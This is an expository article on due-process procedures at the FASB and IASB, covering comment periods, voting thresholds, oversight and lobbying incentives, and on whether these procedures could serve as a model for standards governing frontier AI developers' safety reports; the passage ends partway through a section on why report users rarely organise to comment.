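# Due process in accounting standard setting and its use for AI safety reporting rules

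## Accounting standard setters and AI safety reports

In accounting, due process is the set of published steps that a standard setter must follow before it issues or changes a standard. Accounting standards are rules about what companies include in their financial statements and how they measure it, such as when a sale counts as revenue or whether employee stock options count as a cost. Two private boards write the standards that most large companies follow, and both must publish their proposals for public comment before they decide. Some researchers now propose accounting as a model for AI safety reports, in which AI companies describe the dangers of their models and what they have done about them. The boards have spent half a century writing reporting rules with help from the companies that must follow them, and this has sometimes gone badly.

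### The two boards

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private not-for-profit body in Norwalk, Connecticut, sets US accounting standards for public companies, private companies and not-for-profit organisations that follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), according to the University of Michigan-Flint's *FASB* library guide. FASB cannot itself punish companies that ignore its standards. Its authority over listed companies comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices US securities markets, which endorsed the new board in December 1973 and again in 2003.

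The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) sets accounting standards for much of the rest of the world. It is part of the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) Foundation, a not-for-profit organisation established in 2001. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to apply the IASB's standards, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), so here too governments make a private board's standards compulsory. The foundation's trustees appoint the board members and are accountable to a Monitoring Board of public authorities.

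In accounting, a preparer is an organisation that must produce a report, and a user is anyone who relies on the report to make decisions. The IASB writes its standards for a narrower group of users, namely present and potential investors, lenders and other creditors.

Unlike a legislature, neither FASB nor the IASB can defend an unpopular rule by pointing to an election, and no statute acknowledged FASB's arrangement with the SEC until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The boards' legitimacy (acceptance by those affected that a body has the right to set the rules) therefore depends heavily on procedures that let outsiders follow the argument, take part, and learn why their views were rejected. The boards also consult because their members cannot know in advance how a rule will work inside a bank or an oil company, and most of the people who do know work for the companies that prepare financial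 statements.

### How the procedure arose

Before FASB, the Accounting Principles Board set US accounting standards. It was a committee of the accountants' own professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Its 18 members served part-time and unpaid, and kept their jobs at accounting firms, companies and universities. Criticism of corporate accounts grew through the merger boom of the late 1960s, and in March 1971 the institute appointed a seven-man group under Francis Wheat, a lawyer and former SEC commissioner, to propose a better way to set standards.

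Wheat, Biegler and colleagues (1972), in *Establishing Financial Accounting Standards*, concluded that people would keep doubting whether part-time volunteers were free of client pressure. They proposed a board of seven salaried, full-time members with no other business ties, five of whom would have to agree before a standard could pass. A separate foundation would choose the members and raise the money. They also wanted the board to work in public as far as possible and to keep a public history of each pronouncement. FASB started work in 1973 largely on this plan, but it did not open its own meetings to the public until 1978.

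In December 1976 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee under Senator Lee Metcalf attacked FASB's role in setting accounting standards as a handover of public authority to private interests. The Senate Subcommittee on Reports, Accounting and Management's *Summary of The Accounting Establishment* (1976) reports that FASB received $4.1 million in contributions for 1975, of which the eight largest accounting firms gave $1.6 million and corporations $1.9 million. The Financial Analysts Federation, the sponsor closest to an association of users, gave $7,000. The board had also held a series of private meetings with large accounting firms and big business, but not with any other group.

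FASB already let outsiders comment on its proposals before it adopted them. The Senate staff thought this did little good, because the people who drafted the standards and decided on them still came from one side. On the task force for oil, gas and mining accounts, the staff counted 19 identifiable outside interests and judged that 17 had an actual or potential financial stake in the outcome. They recommended that the federal government set the standards itself, in open meetings.

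The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) and its parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, defended their independence in their *Statement of Position* (1977), but then changed a good deal. FASB's *Response of the Financial Accounting Standards Board And Financial Accounting Foundation* (1978), a reply to questions from Senator Thomas Eagleton, lists the changes. Board meetings had been open since 1 January 1978. Electors from six sponsoring organisations now chose the foundation's trustees, who had previously been chosen by the directors of the accountants' institute. Anyone could read the comment letters in a public reference room, and the board had begun to publish short summaries in lay language before its hearings. FASB presented the changes as an answer to Metcalf's concerns, but it is hard to say how many of them the Senate staff brought about, since the foundation began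 its own review in the same month that the staff's study appeared.

Control of the board remained in dispute even though it held open meetings. After FASB issued a statement on stock options, the Financial Executives Institute, an association of preparers, made proposals in 1996 that the SEC saw as an attempt to bring the board under preparers' control. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board*, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt threatened to withdraw recognition from FASB unless a majority of the foundation's trustees represented the public interest. By July 1996 preparers held only a quarter of the seats. Six years later the Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced donations with a fee on companies that issue securities. Much of FASB's protection against the companies it regulates thus came from the makeup of the foundation's trustees, the change in funding and the SEC's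 threat, rather than from consultation.

The IASB took over the practices of earlier national standard setters and added to them. It adopted transparency measures in 2004, and its trustees published a first handbook of procedure in 2006. The current edition, the IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026), came out in April 2026.

### The steps in order

A major standard passes through roughly the same sequence at both boards:

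1. Agenda consultation: the board asks the public which projects it should take up. The IFRS Foundation now calls this a work plan consultation.
2. Discussion paper: the board sets out a problem, the options and its preliminary views. FASB's nearest equivalent is an invitation to comment.
3. Exposure draft: the board publishes the full text of the standard it proposes.
4. Comment letters: anyone may respond in writing, and the letters go on the public record.
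5. Field test: companies try the draft on their own transactions before it is final. The IFRS Foundation's word is fieldwork, which also covers looser kinds of trial.
6. Vote: the board members approve or reject the final text.
7. Post-implementation review: some years after the standard takes effect, the board checks whether it works as intended.

Real projects do not always follow this sequence. Fieldwork can come before the exposure draft, and the IASB may skip the discussion paper or the fieldwork if it gives its reasons, but it must always publish an exposure draft. Between the comment letters and the vote, FASB staff summarise the letters along with what they have heard from advisory groups, and the board then reworks the proposal in public meetings, according to the accounting firm PwC's podcast. The boards also seek out views themselves. FASB staff had already spoken to more than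 200 investors, accountants, preparers and academics when they opened their 2025 agenda consultation, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *FASB seeks input on standard-setting priorities*.

### What an AI safety report contains

In an AI safety report, a developer states a model's dangerous capabilities, the tests it ran, the safeguards it applied and the incidents that have occurred. The preparers are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of these reports are called system cards or model cards.

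In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed a fuller list of what developers could report. It covers the computing power, data and training methods used to build the model, and the model's current and planned applications. It also covers risks and harms, including incidents and near misses, the results of tests before and after release, and any evidence that the model can deceive people, break into computer systems or help with biological weapons. The tests include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Finally, the list covers what the company does about these risks and harms, from training and monitoring methods to the screening of staff and customers. Kolt and colleagues noted that the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini already reported some of this information.

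They had three groups of readers in mind: government bodies, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society. Investors, customers and the general public may also read such reports. These readers want different things. A biosecurity official needs to know whether a model makes a pathogen easier to build, a rival developer would like to copy a safeguard that worked, and an investor probably wants to know about the risk of lawsuits. The IASB can settle many disputes by asking what providers of capital need to know. Anyone who sets standards for AI safety reports would first have to decide whose needs take priority, which is as much a political decision as a technical one.

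### Who has drawn the parallel, and why

The technologist Tim O'Reilly, who runs the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council with the economist Ilan Strauss, has pressed the comparison hardest. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025), an essay that the project first published in 2024, starts from the stock market crash of 1929. After the crash, the accountants' institute selected the best of the practices that businesses already used and called them generally accepted principles. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 then required companies to report truthfully, regularly and in a standard form, but left the details to the accountants. O'Reilly hopes for a similar process in AI, in which developers share how they measure and control their systems, auditors check them, and an organisation like FASB eventually turns the common practice into "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles".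 He focuses on what companies should disclose and who should verify it, and says very little about how such an organisation should consult before it writes a rule.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, rely more directly on existing law. They want the SEC to require listed companies to report serious AI incidents promptly and describe how they handle AI risk every year, as it has required for cybersecurity since 2023. To show the need, they collected 7,856 AI-related filings of the kind companies use to report important events, from November 2022 to September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals and computing contracts. Kolt and colleagues mention finance more briefly, along with aviation and healthcare, as an industry where safety or risk reporting became routine.

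In both accounting and AI, a small number of preparers hold information that many more people need. Wheat and colleagues counted more than 30 million Americans who owned shares in the early 1970s, and a few years later the two main US exchanges listed 2,641 companies. The imbalance is more extreme in AI, where the preparers are a handful of developers. Accounting has thousands of preparers, and banks, retailers and oil companies often want different things from a standard. By contrast, a few AI developers could agree on a position quite easily, and they employ many of the people who could write an expert letter about it.

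The argument also rests on comparability. The Senate Subcommittee on Reports, Accounting and Management cited a study that found 80 acceptable methods of accounting for 31 kinds of transaction, and its staff complained that a company could show a healthy profit or a severe loss just by choosing among the methods. An AI developer that chooses its own tests and how to present the results has at least as much discretion. O'Reilly warns about tests that serve mainly as marketing.

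### Where the parallel is weak

AI developers have only a few years of practice to standardise, compared with the centuries of business practice that accountants had. O'Reilly's project "didn't get very far initially", by its own account in the foreword to the 2025 reissue of the essay, because it was hard to find a standard language for such a new technology. Its approach is now quite different from having a board write standards. It has turned to the logs and dashboards that technology companies already keep for their own use, and to building disclosure into the protocols that software systems use to communicate.

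Speed is part of the same difficulty. The IASB must consult on its agenda at least every five years, which suits accounting, where the main questions last for decades. Kolt and colleagues used GPT-4 and Claude 3 as their examples in April 2024. On a five-year cycle, a consultation opened that month might not be followed by another until 2029. An AI standard setter could choose a shorter timetable, but that would give outsiders who have no staff ready less time to respond.

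A listed company's financial statements are public by design, but some AI safety information should not be published. A full account of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen, for example, would itself be dangerous. Kolt and colleagues therefore sort information by recipient. Details of how a company trains its models would go only to governments. Findings about risks and safeguards would also go to experts who can keep them secure and to developers that contribute information of their own. Accounting boards face a milder form of this problem. The IASB's chair may withhold a meeting paper that contains commercially sensitive material, and the IFRS Foundation expects this to be rare. With AI, it would be common. A board could still publish the text of a proposed standard, since a rule can state openly what a developer must report and to whom. Secrecy would do more damage to the other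 steps of due process. Members of the public can hardly judge whether a disclosure is useful without seeing a completed one, and much of what a field test found might have to stay confidential.

The hardest difference, I think one may fairly say, is measurement.

Accountants express an asset's value in money, and an auditor can check it against records, even though accountants can argue for years over how to value the asset. No comparable unit exists for a model's ability to deceive its users or assist an attacker. When a test finds nothing, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Kolt and colleagues also point out that a method for making a model behave as intended is both a fact about the model's capabilities and a safeguard, and they decline to draw a precise line between the two categories.

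Accounting standard setting began before accountants had agreed on how to measure. Forty years after the first securities law, companies still had those 80 methods to choose from, and people cited that disorder as one reason for wanting a stronger standard setter. But each of those methods produced a usable figure, whereas an AI standard setter may find that no existing test is good enough to become the standard.

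Strauss and colleagues avoid the need to score abstract capabilities by asking about consequences for the business. A company would report whatever a reasonable investor would consider important, a test that courts and company lawyers already know how to apply. But because the test is based on shareholders' interests, a capability that threatens outsiders far more than it threatens the company's finances could go unreported.

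## What the rulebooks require between a proposal and a final standard

An outsider's best chance to change an accounting standard comes between the first published proposal and the final vote. During this period, the IASB follows the IFRS Foundation's Due Process Handbook, and FASB follows its own Rules of Procedure. Both rulebooks cover who sees a proposal, how long people have to comment, how many board members must agree, and who checks that the board followed the rules. They include little about what a good standard contains.

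The handbook now also covers a second board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which has operated since 2022 and sets rules for what companies tell investors about sustainability. The ISSB writes only disclosure requirements, as a standard setter for AI safety reports presumably would. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Amendments to the Due Process Handbook* (2026), a summary of the latest revision and the comments on it, a very small number of respondents thought the ISSB might need a more tailored procedure because its standards are less mature. The Due Process Oversight Committee (DPOC), a group of trustees that checks whether the boards followed their procedures, kept a single procedure for both boards, noting that nobody had suggested a specific difference. This is mildly encouraging for using the procedure in a field as young as AI safety.

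### Compulsory steps and steps the board may skip

Before the IASB can issue a standard, it has to do five things:

- debate the proposals in public meetings;
- publish a draft of the standard for comment, for a minimum period;
- consider the comment letters in a timely manner;
- consider whether to publish a revised draft for a second round of comment;
- consult its advisory bodies, including a forum of national standard setters, on its work plan and major projects.

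The IFRS Foundation describes these steps as the minimum needed to protect the integrity of standard setting, and they are fairly light. Only the public debate and the published draft require the board to do more than consider something. The board must consider the comment letters and whether to hold a second round of comment, but it may reject every letter and decide against a second round.

Under a "comply or explain" rule, the board may skip a discussion paper, fieldwork, public hearings or a consultative group for a major project if it explains why to the Due Process Oversight Committee (DPOC). If it skips the consultative group or fieldwork, it must also explain why on the project's web page.

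Of these four, the discussion paper probably matters most to an outsider. The board publishes it before committing to a text, and it has to convey any significant differences of view among its members. By the time the board publishes an exposure draft, it has settled the main technical questions and written out the whole standard, so a respondent who thinks the project rests on a mistake is asking the board to abandon years of work. The board may go straight to an exposure draft if it is satisfied that it understands the problem and the possible solutions well enough, perhaps because it already has a research paper or responses to an earlier request for information.

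Since its 2026 revision, the handbook has also stated that a board such as the IASB can include another body's requirements in a proposal, but must still put them through its own due process, whatever consultation the other body held. A similar rule would be important in AI because developers and their associations are likely to have written the first usable text on any reporting question, and a standard setter in a hurry could otherwise adopt it unchanged.

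### Votes and private meetings

Board members take a tentative vote on each technical question that the staff bring to a public meeting, and a simple majority is generally enough to decide which alternative the staff write up. The formal vote comes later, outside the meeting, when each member receives the complete document and votes for or against it by ballot.

A discussion paper needs support from more than half of the board's members. An exposure draft or a final standard needs a supermajority, which the IFRS Foundation defines as eight votes on a board of 13 or fewer members and nine votes on a board of 14. An abstention counts as a vote against, and members may not vote by proxy. Members must vote on a standard as a whole, so a member who lost several of the tentative votes has to decide whether the standard would still improve financial reporting overall. The foundation says it has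 set a high threshold for dissent.

The public can watch the technical debates live on the foundation's website or later as recordings. Staff papers normally go to members at least ten days before a meeting, and the public can read most of them. At least once a year, the staff must report how many papers they distributed less than five working days ahead, and why. Timing matters because an observer who receives a complicated paper on the morning of the meeting cannot follow the argument, and perhaps a board member cannot either.

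Members may also discuss technical matters in private, as long as too few attend to block a standard. On a board of 14, a standard needs nine votes to pass, so six members can block it and no more than five may attend a private meeting. On a board of 12, where eight votes pass a standard and five members can block it, the limit is four. The same limit applies when a consultative group meets board members in private, and to the number of members assigned to advise the staff on a project.

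The limit is meant to stop a group large enough to block a proposal from settling the matter before the public debate begins. But it applies to each meeting separately, so staff could take the same question to groups of five, five and four members and reach all 14. The only safeguard against this is the general principle that small meetings must not undermine full and open discussion in public, which is much harder to enforce than a limit on numbers.

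### The comment period

The IASB normally allows at least 120 days for comment on a discussion paper or an exposure draft. For an exposure draft the exceptions become harder to obtain as the period gets shorter:

- A package of minor improvements gets at least 90 days.
- If a matter is both narrow and urgent, the board may go below 120 days, to a minimum of 30, with the DPOC's approval.
- Below 30 days, the circumstances must be exceptional and at least 75% of the trustees must approve.
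- The board can never drop the comment period altogether.

A large bank or a frontier developer can assign a team to a draft on the day it appears, but a university researcher or a small charity has to find out that the draft exists and then find time to read it. Because AI changes quickly, standard setters would face constant pressure to use the urgent route, and each use would favour the respondents who need the least notice. This alone seems a good reason to copy the IASB's practice of sending requests for the urgent route to a committee outside the board.

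The foundation publishes all the letters on its website. A board may also let people respond through an online survey, and since the 2026 revision the foundation has committed to publishing those responses there too. The staff then summarise the letters for a public meeting, as FASB's staff do.

The board weighs the letters by the strength of their analysis and evidence. The staff may report how far opinions differ by type of respondent, sector or region, and a board can use this breakdown to identify groups it hasn't heard from and seek their views. But the handbook has no formula that gives an investor's letter more weight than a company's, or a hundred letters more weight than one.

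Forty letters making the same argument should count for about as much as one, which makes it harder for a company to gain influence by organising a letter-writing campaign. This favours companies with good data. A utility knows what a new system would cost it and how its contracts work, while an investor can mostly only say that the information would be useful. The imbalance would be worse in AI, where the developer may be the only party that has run the relevant test.

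Confidentiality makes this harder to correct. The foundation may withhold sensitive parts of a letter, as it may with meeting papers. In AI safety, the most persuasive part of a developer's letter might be unpublished test results. If a board relied on them, outsiders could not check them or reply. An AI standard setter might have to give such evidence less weight or pay someone independent to examine it.

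### When the board must ask again

Boards nearly always change a proposal after reading the comments. They must then decide whether the changes call for re-exposure, a second round of comment on a revised draft. Under the IFRS Foundation's criteria, the board identifies any substantial new issues that emerged during the comment period. It also asks whether it understands the likely effects and whether the exposure draft presented the various viewpoints properly.

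Whether the board holds a second round of comment depends mostly on two further questions. The first is whether it has made any fundamental change that respondents had no opportunity to comment on, because neither the draft nor the reasons published with it discussed the idea. The second is whether the board would learn anything new from another round. If the changes respond to the feedback and new concerns are unlikely, the board goes ahead without one. It may also weigh the drawbacks of delay and any extra consultation it has held in the meantime. The board decides in a public meeting. A second comment period normally lasts at least 90 days.

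This test has a weakness that well-organised preparers could exploit. Suppose an exposure draft proposes a demanding disclosure and mentions that the board considered a milder version and rejected it. Companies write in large numbers to ask for the milder version. Users who are content with the draft don't write, because nobody has yet threatened it. The board then switches to the milder version, and can fairly say that the change responds to feedback and that everyone had the chance to comment on it. Yet the users who lose by the change may never have defended the original text.

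Until the 2026 revision, the criteria also gave less weight to changes in disclosure than to changes in recognition and measurement, the rules that decide which items enter the accounts and at what value. The DPOC removed that ranking because the ISSB deals only in disclosure and some IASB projects cover only presentation and disclosure. Under the old wording, a body that wrote only disclosure rules could have justified never consulting a second time.

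### Reasons, costs and dissents

The IASB publishes a basis for conclusions with each standard, explaining its decisions and its responses to comments on the exposure draft. For a new standard or major amendment, it also publishes a feedback statement that summarises the main comments and the board's response. A major standard also has a separate effects analysis, which sets out the likely costs and benefits and how the board assessed them.

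The board compares the proposed standard with existing requirements. It considers how the change would affect the comparability of reports and people's decisions, and what it would cost companies at the start and every year afterwards. It does not have to quantify the overall effect, and the IFRS Foundation regards the broad economic consequences as generally impossible to quantify. The board also considers what users would spend on working out a substitute if a company did not supply the information. Preparers can usually produce the information more cheaply than users can. A safety researcher who has to guess at a model's abilities from outside bears the same kind of cost. Developers are unlikely to mention this cost in their letters, so someone has to list it in advance.

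Members who vote against a standard must explain why, and the board publishes their reasons with the basis for conclusions. FASB does the same, and names the members on each side. This makes it harder for a board to present a disputed decision as a technical consensus, and respondents on the losing side can see that someone took their argument seriously. Jiang, Wang and Wangerin (2018), in *How does the FASB make decisions?*, analysed FASB members' dissents and found some evidence that the stated reasons were associated with the members' professional backgrounds. Background did not fully explain members' positions on fair value, the practice of carrying assets at current market prices, because those positions varied with the context. Even so, who sits on a board evidently has some effect on its decisions that consultation does not remove.

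### How the DPOC checks the boards

Before the IASB issues a standard, its technical staff write a paper on how the project followed due process. The paper covers the steps the board took, how widely it consulted, which parts of the standard are likely to be controversial, and why it skipped any comply-or-explain steps. It also gives the staff's opinion on whether the board has complied. The board uses the paper to assess its own compliance. The Due Process Oversight Committee (DPOC) then reviews the evidence with the board's representatives and confirms that its review is complete. The committee meets in public and decides by simple majority, and its support staff take no part in the technical work.

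All of this depends on what the board and its staff report about themselves. The foundation states that there is "currently no intention to verify the information provided by a board", and gives as its reason that the boards and the DPOC operate so transparently. The DPOC can ask its own staff to review any of the information, but does not do so routinely.

Transparency is a reasonable substitute for verification when the public can see the step. Anyone can check that a draft stayed open for 120 days or that a letter is on the website. But transparency is a poor substitute when outsiders cannot easily check what happened, such as whether a staff summary fairly described 200 letters or what a company told four board members in private. An outsider with enough time could compare all the letters with the summary, but the people most likely to do so work for large respondents.

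Anybody may complain to the DPOC about a breach. The foundation posts the complaint on its website with the complainant's name, the staff's response and the committee's reply. If the board has not yet issued the standard, it may not complete that phase of the project until the committee or the trustees have dealt with the complaint. A standard already issued remains valid. The committee may order extra steps to repair a breach, or none if it concludes the breach did no harm.

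The DPOC has no say over the technical content of a standard, and neither it nor the trustees may treat dislike of a technical conclusion as evidence of a breach. So a company that lost the argument before the board cannot reargue it before the trustees. But a company can still delay a project by complaining about procedure while it is under way, since the rule that halts the phase applies to serious and tactical complaints alike. The main deterrent is publication of the complainant's name.

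### How FASB differs

FASB follows much the same sequence with a smaller board, lower voting thresholds and shorter deadlines. The table draws on FASB's *Rules of Procedure* (2011) and on later changes to how the board sets its agenda and how the trustees oversee the board.

| | IASB | FASB |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds a project | A majority of members present at a public meeting | A majority of the board at a public meeting; until 2013, the chair alone |
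| Votes for an exposure draft or final standard | 8 on a board of up to 13; 9 on a board of 14 | 4 of 7 |
| Comment period for a major proposal | Normally at least 120 days | Generally 60 days or longer |
| Very short comment periods | Under 30 days only if 75% of trustees approve | Under 15 days after consulting the trustees |
| Hearings and roundtables | Comply or explain | Whenever the board judges one necessary |
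| Costs and benefits | Effects analysis for each major standard | Standards only where expected benefits exceed perceived costs |
| Oversight | The DPOC | A trustees' committee, with the SEC behind it |
| Complaints about procedure | Published with the complainant's name | May be anonymous |

The oddest feature of the 2011 rules was that the chair alone could add or remove a project after consulting colleagues, subject only to the trustees' oversight. Accounting Today's *FASB and GASB Become More Democratic* reported that the trustees ended this arrangement in 2013, at the suggestion of the chairs of FASB and its sister board for state and local governments. A company that wants to keep a subject off the agenda now has to convince four members instead of just the chair. In March 2026, for example, the members voted unanimously in public to take on a project about how to tell liabilities from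 equity, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Accounting Board to Tackle Knotty Debt and Equity Guidance* (2026).

The number of votes FASB needs to pass a standard has changed three times. The board began by requiring five votes out of seven, as the Wheat group had recommended. The SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting* recounts that the trustees thought this was too high and lowered it to four in 1977. They brought back the supermajority in 1991 to try to slow down controversial standards, then returned to a simple majority in 2002.

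The size of the majority required can determine whether a standard passes. In June 2025, FASB voted 4–3 to require companies to record the value of government grants (The Wall Street Journal, *New U.S. Accounting Rule to Establish How Companies Must Record Government Grants*, 2025), and it issued the final text that December. Four votes would not have been enough under the rule in force from 1991 to 2002. The same proportional split would also have failed on a 14-member IASB, where it would have produced eight votes, one short of the nine required.

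FASB sets its comment periods by judgement. Under its rules, it must weigh the complexity of the proposal, the time people need and the urgency. The rules give 60 days as an example for a major change and 25 days for a narrow one. The length of a period can seem out of step with the difficulty of the proposal. CFO Dive reported a 60-day period for changes to hedge accounting, a notoriously difficult subject, and, in a separate report, 90 days for a package of more than 30 minor clarifications. FASB must announce a roundtable or hearing at least 30 days ahead. Anyone may ask to take part, and the board tries to include everyone who asks in time. It may require written comments as a condition of taking part, and it must publish either a transcript or a report that identifies the participants.

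FASB commits to issuing a standard only when the expected benefits exceed the perceived costs, although it admits that reliable calculations are seldom possible. Under the same rules, it also aims for neutral information, which is not slanted to push behaviour in any direction. A company that objects to a standard because investors will react badly to the truth therefore gives the board no reason to change it. This principle would be awkward for an AI standard setter to borrow, because many people want AI safety reports in the hope that publication will make developers behave more carefully.

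FASB's trustees oversee its procedures through a committee. In 2018 the committee met regularly with the chair to discuss progress on projects, adherence to due process and outside influences on the board, according to the Financial Accounting Foundation's *Messages from the FAF, FASB, and GASB Leaders*. In 2023 the trustees began to livestream parts of the committee's meetings and opened an online form for complaints. A complaint has to describe the alleged failure with reasonable specificity and should ideally cite the bylaw concerned, according to TSCPA's *Financial Accounting Foundation Enhances Stakeholder Feedback Procedures*. Anonymity protects a junior accountant who fears an employer, but it also helps a large company hide an attempt to obstruct. The IASB's rule gives the accountant less protection but makes it harder for the company to hide.

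The foundation's bylaws also bar the trustees from any part in setting technical standards and from using the budget to influence the agenda, according to *What is the role of the FAF?*, an older article by one of the trustees. These limits matter wherever donors or industry representatives sit among the trustees, because they could otherwise use their position to influence standards. Each year the SEC reviews the fee that now funds FASB, so a public agency has regular contact with the board's finances even though it leaves the standards to the board.

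### One standard from proposal to use

IFRS 20, the IASB's new standard on regulated prices, illustrates roughly how long this process takes. It applies to companies, such as electricity, water and gas suppliers, for which a regulator decides how much they may charge and when. A supplier may deliver power in one year but have to wait until a later year to recover part of the cost from customers, so its accounts for the first year look worse than its real position. According to the IFRS Foundation's *IASB issues IFRS 20* (2026), the standard is meant to show investors how such regulation affects a company's performance, financial position and future cash flows.

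The IASB had issued a stopgap standard, IFRS 14, in January 2014. It let companies adopting international standards for the first time keep their previous national treatment of these items. BDO's *IASB publishes IFRS 20* (2026) reports that very few companies ever applied it, and Forvis Mazars' *IASB publishes new standard on rate regulated activities (IFRS 20)* notes that the European Commission halted the process of endorsing it for use in the European Union. A standard can therefore meet every procedural requirement and still not gain the support of the governments that would have to make it compulsory.

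The later dates are these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | The IASB publishes the exposure draft |
| 2021 to 2026 | The board works through the comments and revises the text |
| 27 May 2026 | The IASB issues IFRS 20 with its basis for conclusions |
| 1 January 2029 | Companies must start to apply it |
| By about the start of 2034 | The board would normally begin its post-implementation review |

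Five years and four months passed between the exposure draft and the final standard, about sixteen times the normal comment period of 120 days. After the comment period closed, anyone who wanted to influence the text had to follow the board's public meetings, read the staff papers and find occasions to talk to staff and board members. A utility with an accounting policy department can do this for five years, but a pension fund that holds shares in 2,000 companies probably won't, even if it wrote an excellent comment letter in 2021.

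The foundation revised its own handbook faster. The DPOC published an exposure draft in December 2024 and allowed 100 days for responses. It received 39 letters, a small number for rules that govern how the boards consult the public, though few people follow questions of procedure. The DPOC considered the letters in June 2025 and March 2026 and published the new edition in April 2026, about 16 months after the draft. Respondents wrote most about post-implementation reviews and a set of voluntary industry standards that the ISSB had taken over. Some objected to using "financial reporting" to cover sustainability disclosures as well as accounts. The DPOC kept the term, explaining that the boards already used it that way.

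### What holds a powerful commenter back

Few of these rules limit what a powerful company may say or how often. The rules that do restrain it mostly keep it from winning without an argument. A company cannot get a rule passed without public notice, because the comment period is required even in urgent cases. It also cannot win by the number of letters alone or appeal to the trustees on the substance of a rule.

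A supermajority requirement protects whoever prefers things as they are. On a 14-member IASB, a company needs nine members on its side to get a new standard but only six to stop one. At FASB it needs four for either. Preparers have more often resisted new standards than sought them, and the trustees who raised the threshold in 1991 meant it to slow controversial standards down. In AI, where few reporting standards exist, a high threshold would favor any developer that was content to have none. It would also make it harder for developers to push through a weak standard of their own design, but for a first set of reporting rules, delay looks like the greater danger.

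The published letters, recorded meetings, basis for conclusions and dissents let others trace influence on a standard afterwards, though they do not prevent it. A reader can take a paragraph of an exposure draft, find the letters that criticized it, watch the meeting at which the board conceded, and judge whether the stated reason holds up. The prospect of this scrutiny probably makes boards more careful, since a member who changes sides after a weak letter has to do so in a recorded meeting.

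Tracing influence takes a lot of work, however, and the official summaries help little. The IFRS Foundation's feedback statement on the handbook attributes views to "some respondents", "a few respondents" or "a very small number of respondents", without names or counts. A reader who wants to know whether the objections came from auditors, companies or investors has to read the 39 letters. An AI standard setter could easily improve on this by publishing a table of who asked for each change and whether they got it.

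The influence of advisory groups is even harder to trace, because their members can shape a proposal before there is a draft to comment on. In Thomson Reuters' *Early Warning System or Echo Chamber?* (2026), a senior accountant complained anonymously that FASB appears to recycle the same people through its groups, including former staff, and that this narrows the range of thought. FASB declined to comment. The DPOC, which is outside the board, reviews the membership of the IASB's groups for balance.

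## Why affected companies write letters and report users rarely do

Anyone may send the IASB or FASB a comment letter, but a good one takes skilled people days to write. Much of the research on who goes to this trouble starts from a model in Sutton's *Lobbying of accounting standard-setting bodies in the U.K. and the U.S.A.* (1984). Sutton adapted it from the economist Anthony Downs, who had treated voting as a matter of costs and benefits. In this model, a party lobbies when:

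gain at stake × change in probability > cost of lobbying

The gain at stake is how much better off the party would be if the board decided in its favor, so avoiding a loss counts as a gain. The change in probability is how much more likely lobbying makes that decision. A company that thinks the board has already made up its mind will stay silent however much it stands to lose.

Procházka (2015), in *Lobbying on the IASB Standards*, points out that a letter takes roughly the same effort to write whatever its subject, so important projects should attract more letters. Between 2006 and 2014, exposure drafts for the IASB's major projects did draw nearly three times as many letters on average as those for minor amendments. For the same reason, Sutton expected large companies to lobby more than small ones.

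Sutton also expected preparers to lobby far more than users. Gilfedder and O hOgartaigh (1997), in *The Grasshoppers and the Great Cattle*, explain this partly by diversification. Most investors spread their money over many assets and can sell one that disappoints them, whereas a company cannot easily change its line of business. Its loan agreements and managers' bonuses may also depend on reported figures, so a new standard can quickly cost it money. Users gain better information, which rarely brings them cash straight away. According to Georgiou (2010), in *The IASB standard-setting process*, that benefit is also difficult and costly to measure.

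The model also implies that lobbying is most effective early, because a board is easier to persuade before it has committed to a text. Kabir's *The IASB standard-setting literature*, a review of 75 studies, reports mixed evidence that people act on this. One reason may be that early lobbying also takes more work, since someone has to follow the board's work before it first consults the public.

### Five developers and 10,000 users

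Suppose a standard setter proposes that frontier developers disclose more about how they test their models. Five developers would each lose $4 million. Ten thousand users, say businesses that buy AI systems, would each gain $5,000 because they could drop some of their own checks. Each letter shifts the chance that the standard setter adopts the rule by one percentage point in the writer's favour. All the figures are invented.

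| | Developers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5 | 10,000 |
| Effect of the rule on each | Loses $4 million | Gains $5,000 |
| Expected value of a letter to its writer | $40,000 | $50 |
| Cost of a letter | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Decision | Writes | Stays silent |
| Effect of the rule on the whole group | Loses $20 million | Gains $50 million |

The rule would have a net benefit of $30 million, yet all five comment letters oppose it. If the effects of the letters add up, they make adoption five percentage points less likely. The developers would then have spent $100,000 to reduce the two groups' combined expected benefit by $1.5 million.

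Small changes to the figures would not alter this result. A developer gains from writing as long as its letter shifts the probability of the outcome it wants by more than half a percentage point. A user would not gain even if the letter were certain to decide the outcome, because it costs as much as the rule is worth to the user. Earlier consultation does not help users much either. If a letter at the discussion paper stage shifted the probability by three points instead of one, it would be worth $120,000 to a developer and $150 to a user.

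Now suppose that each user would gain only $500. The rule would then bring users $5 million in total and cost developers $20 million, so the board should drop it. But users would stay silent in both cases, so the board would receive the same five letters and could not tell from them whether the rule is worth having. Gilfedder and O hOgartaigh took their title from Edmund Burke, who warned against assuming that a few noisy grasshoppers are the only inhabitants of a field where thousands of cattle chew the cud in silence. To find out what the silent users want, a board has to estimate the benefits itself or ask them.

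### Why the users do not band together

One letter on behalf of all 10,000 users would be worth $500,000 to them, a hundred times its $5,000 cost. If they shared the cost equally, each would pay 50 cents for an expected gain of $50. Just 100 users could break even by paying $50 each.

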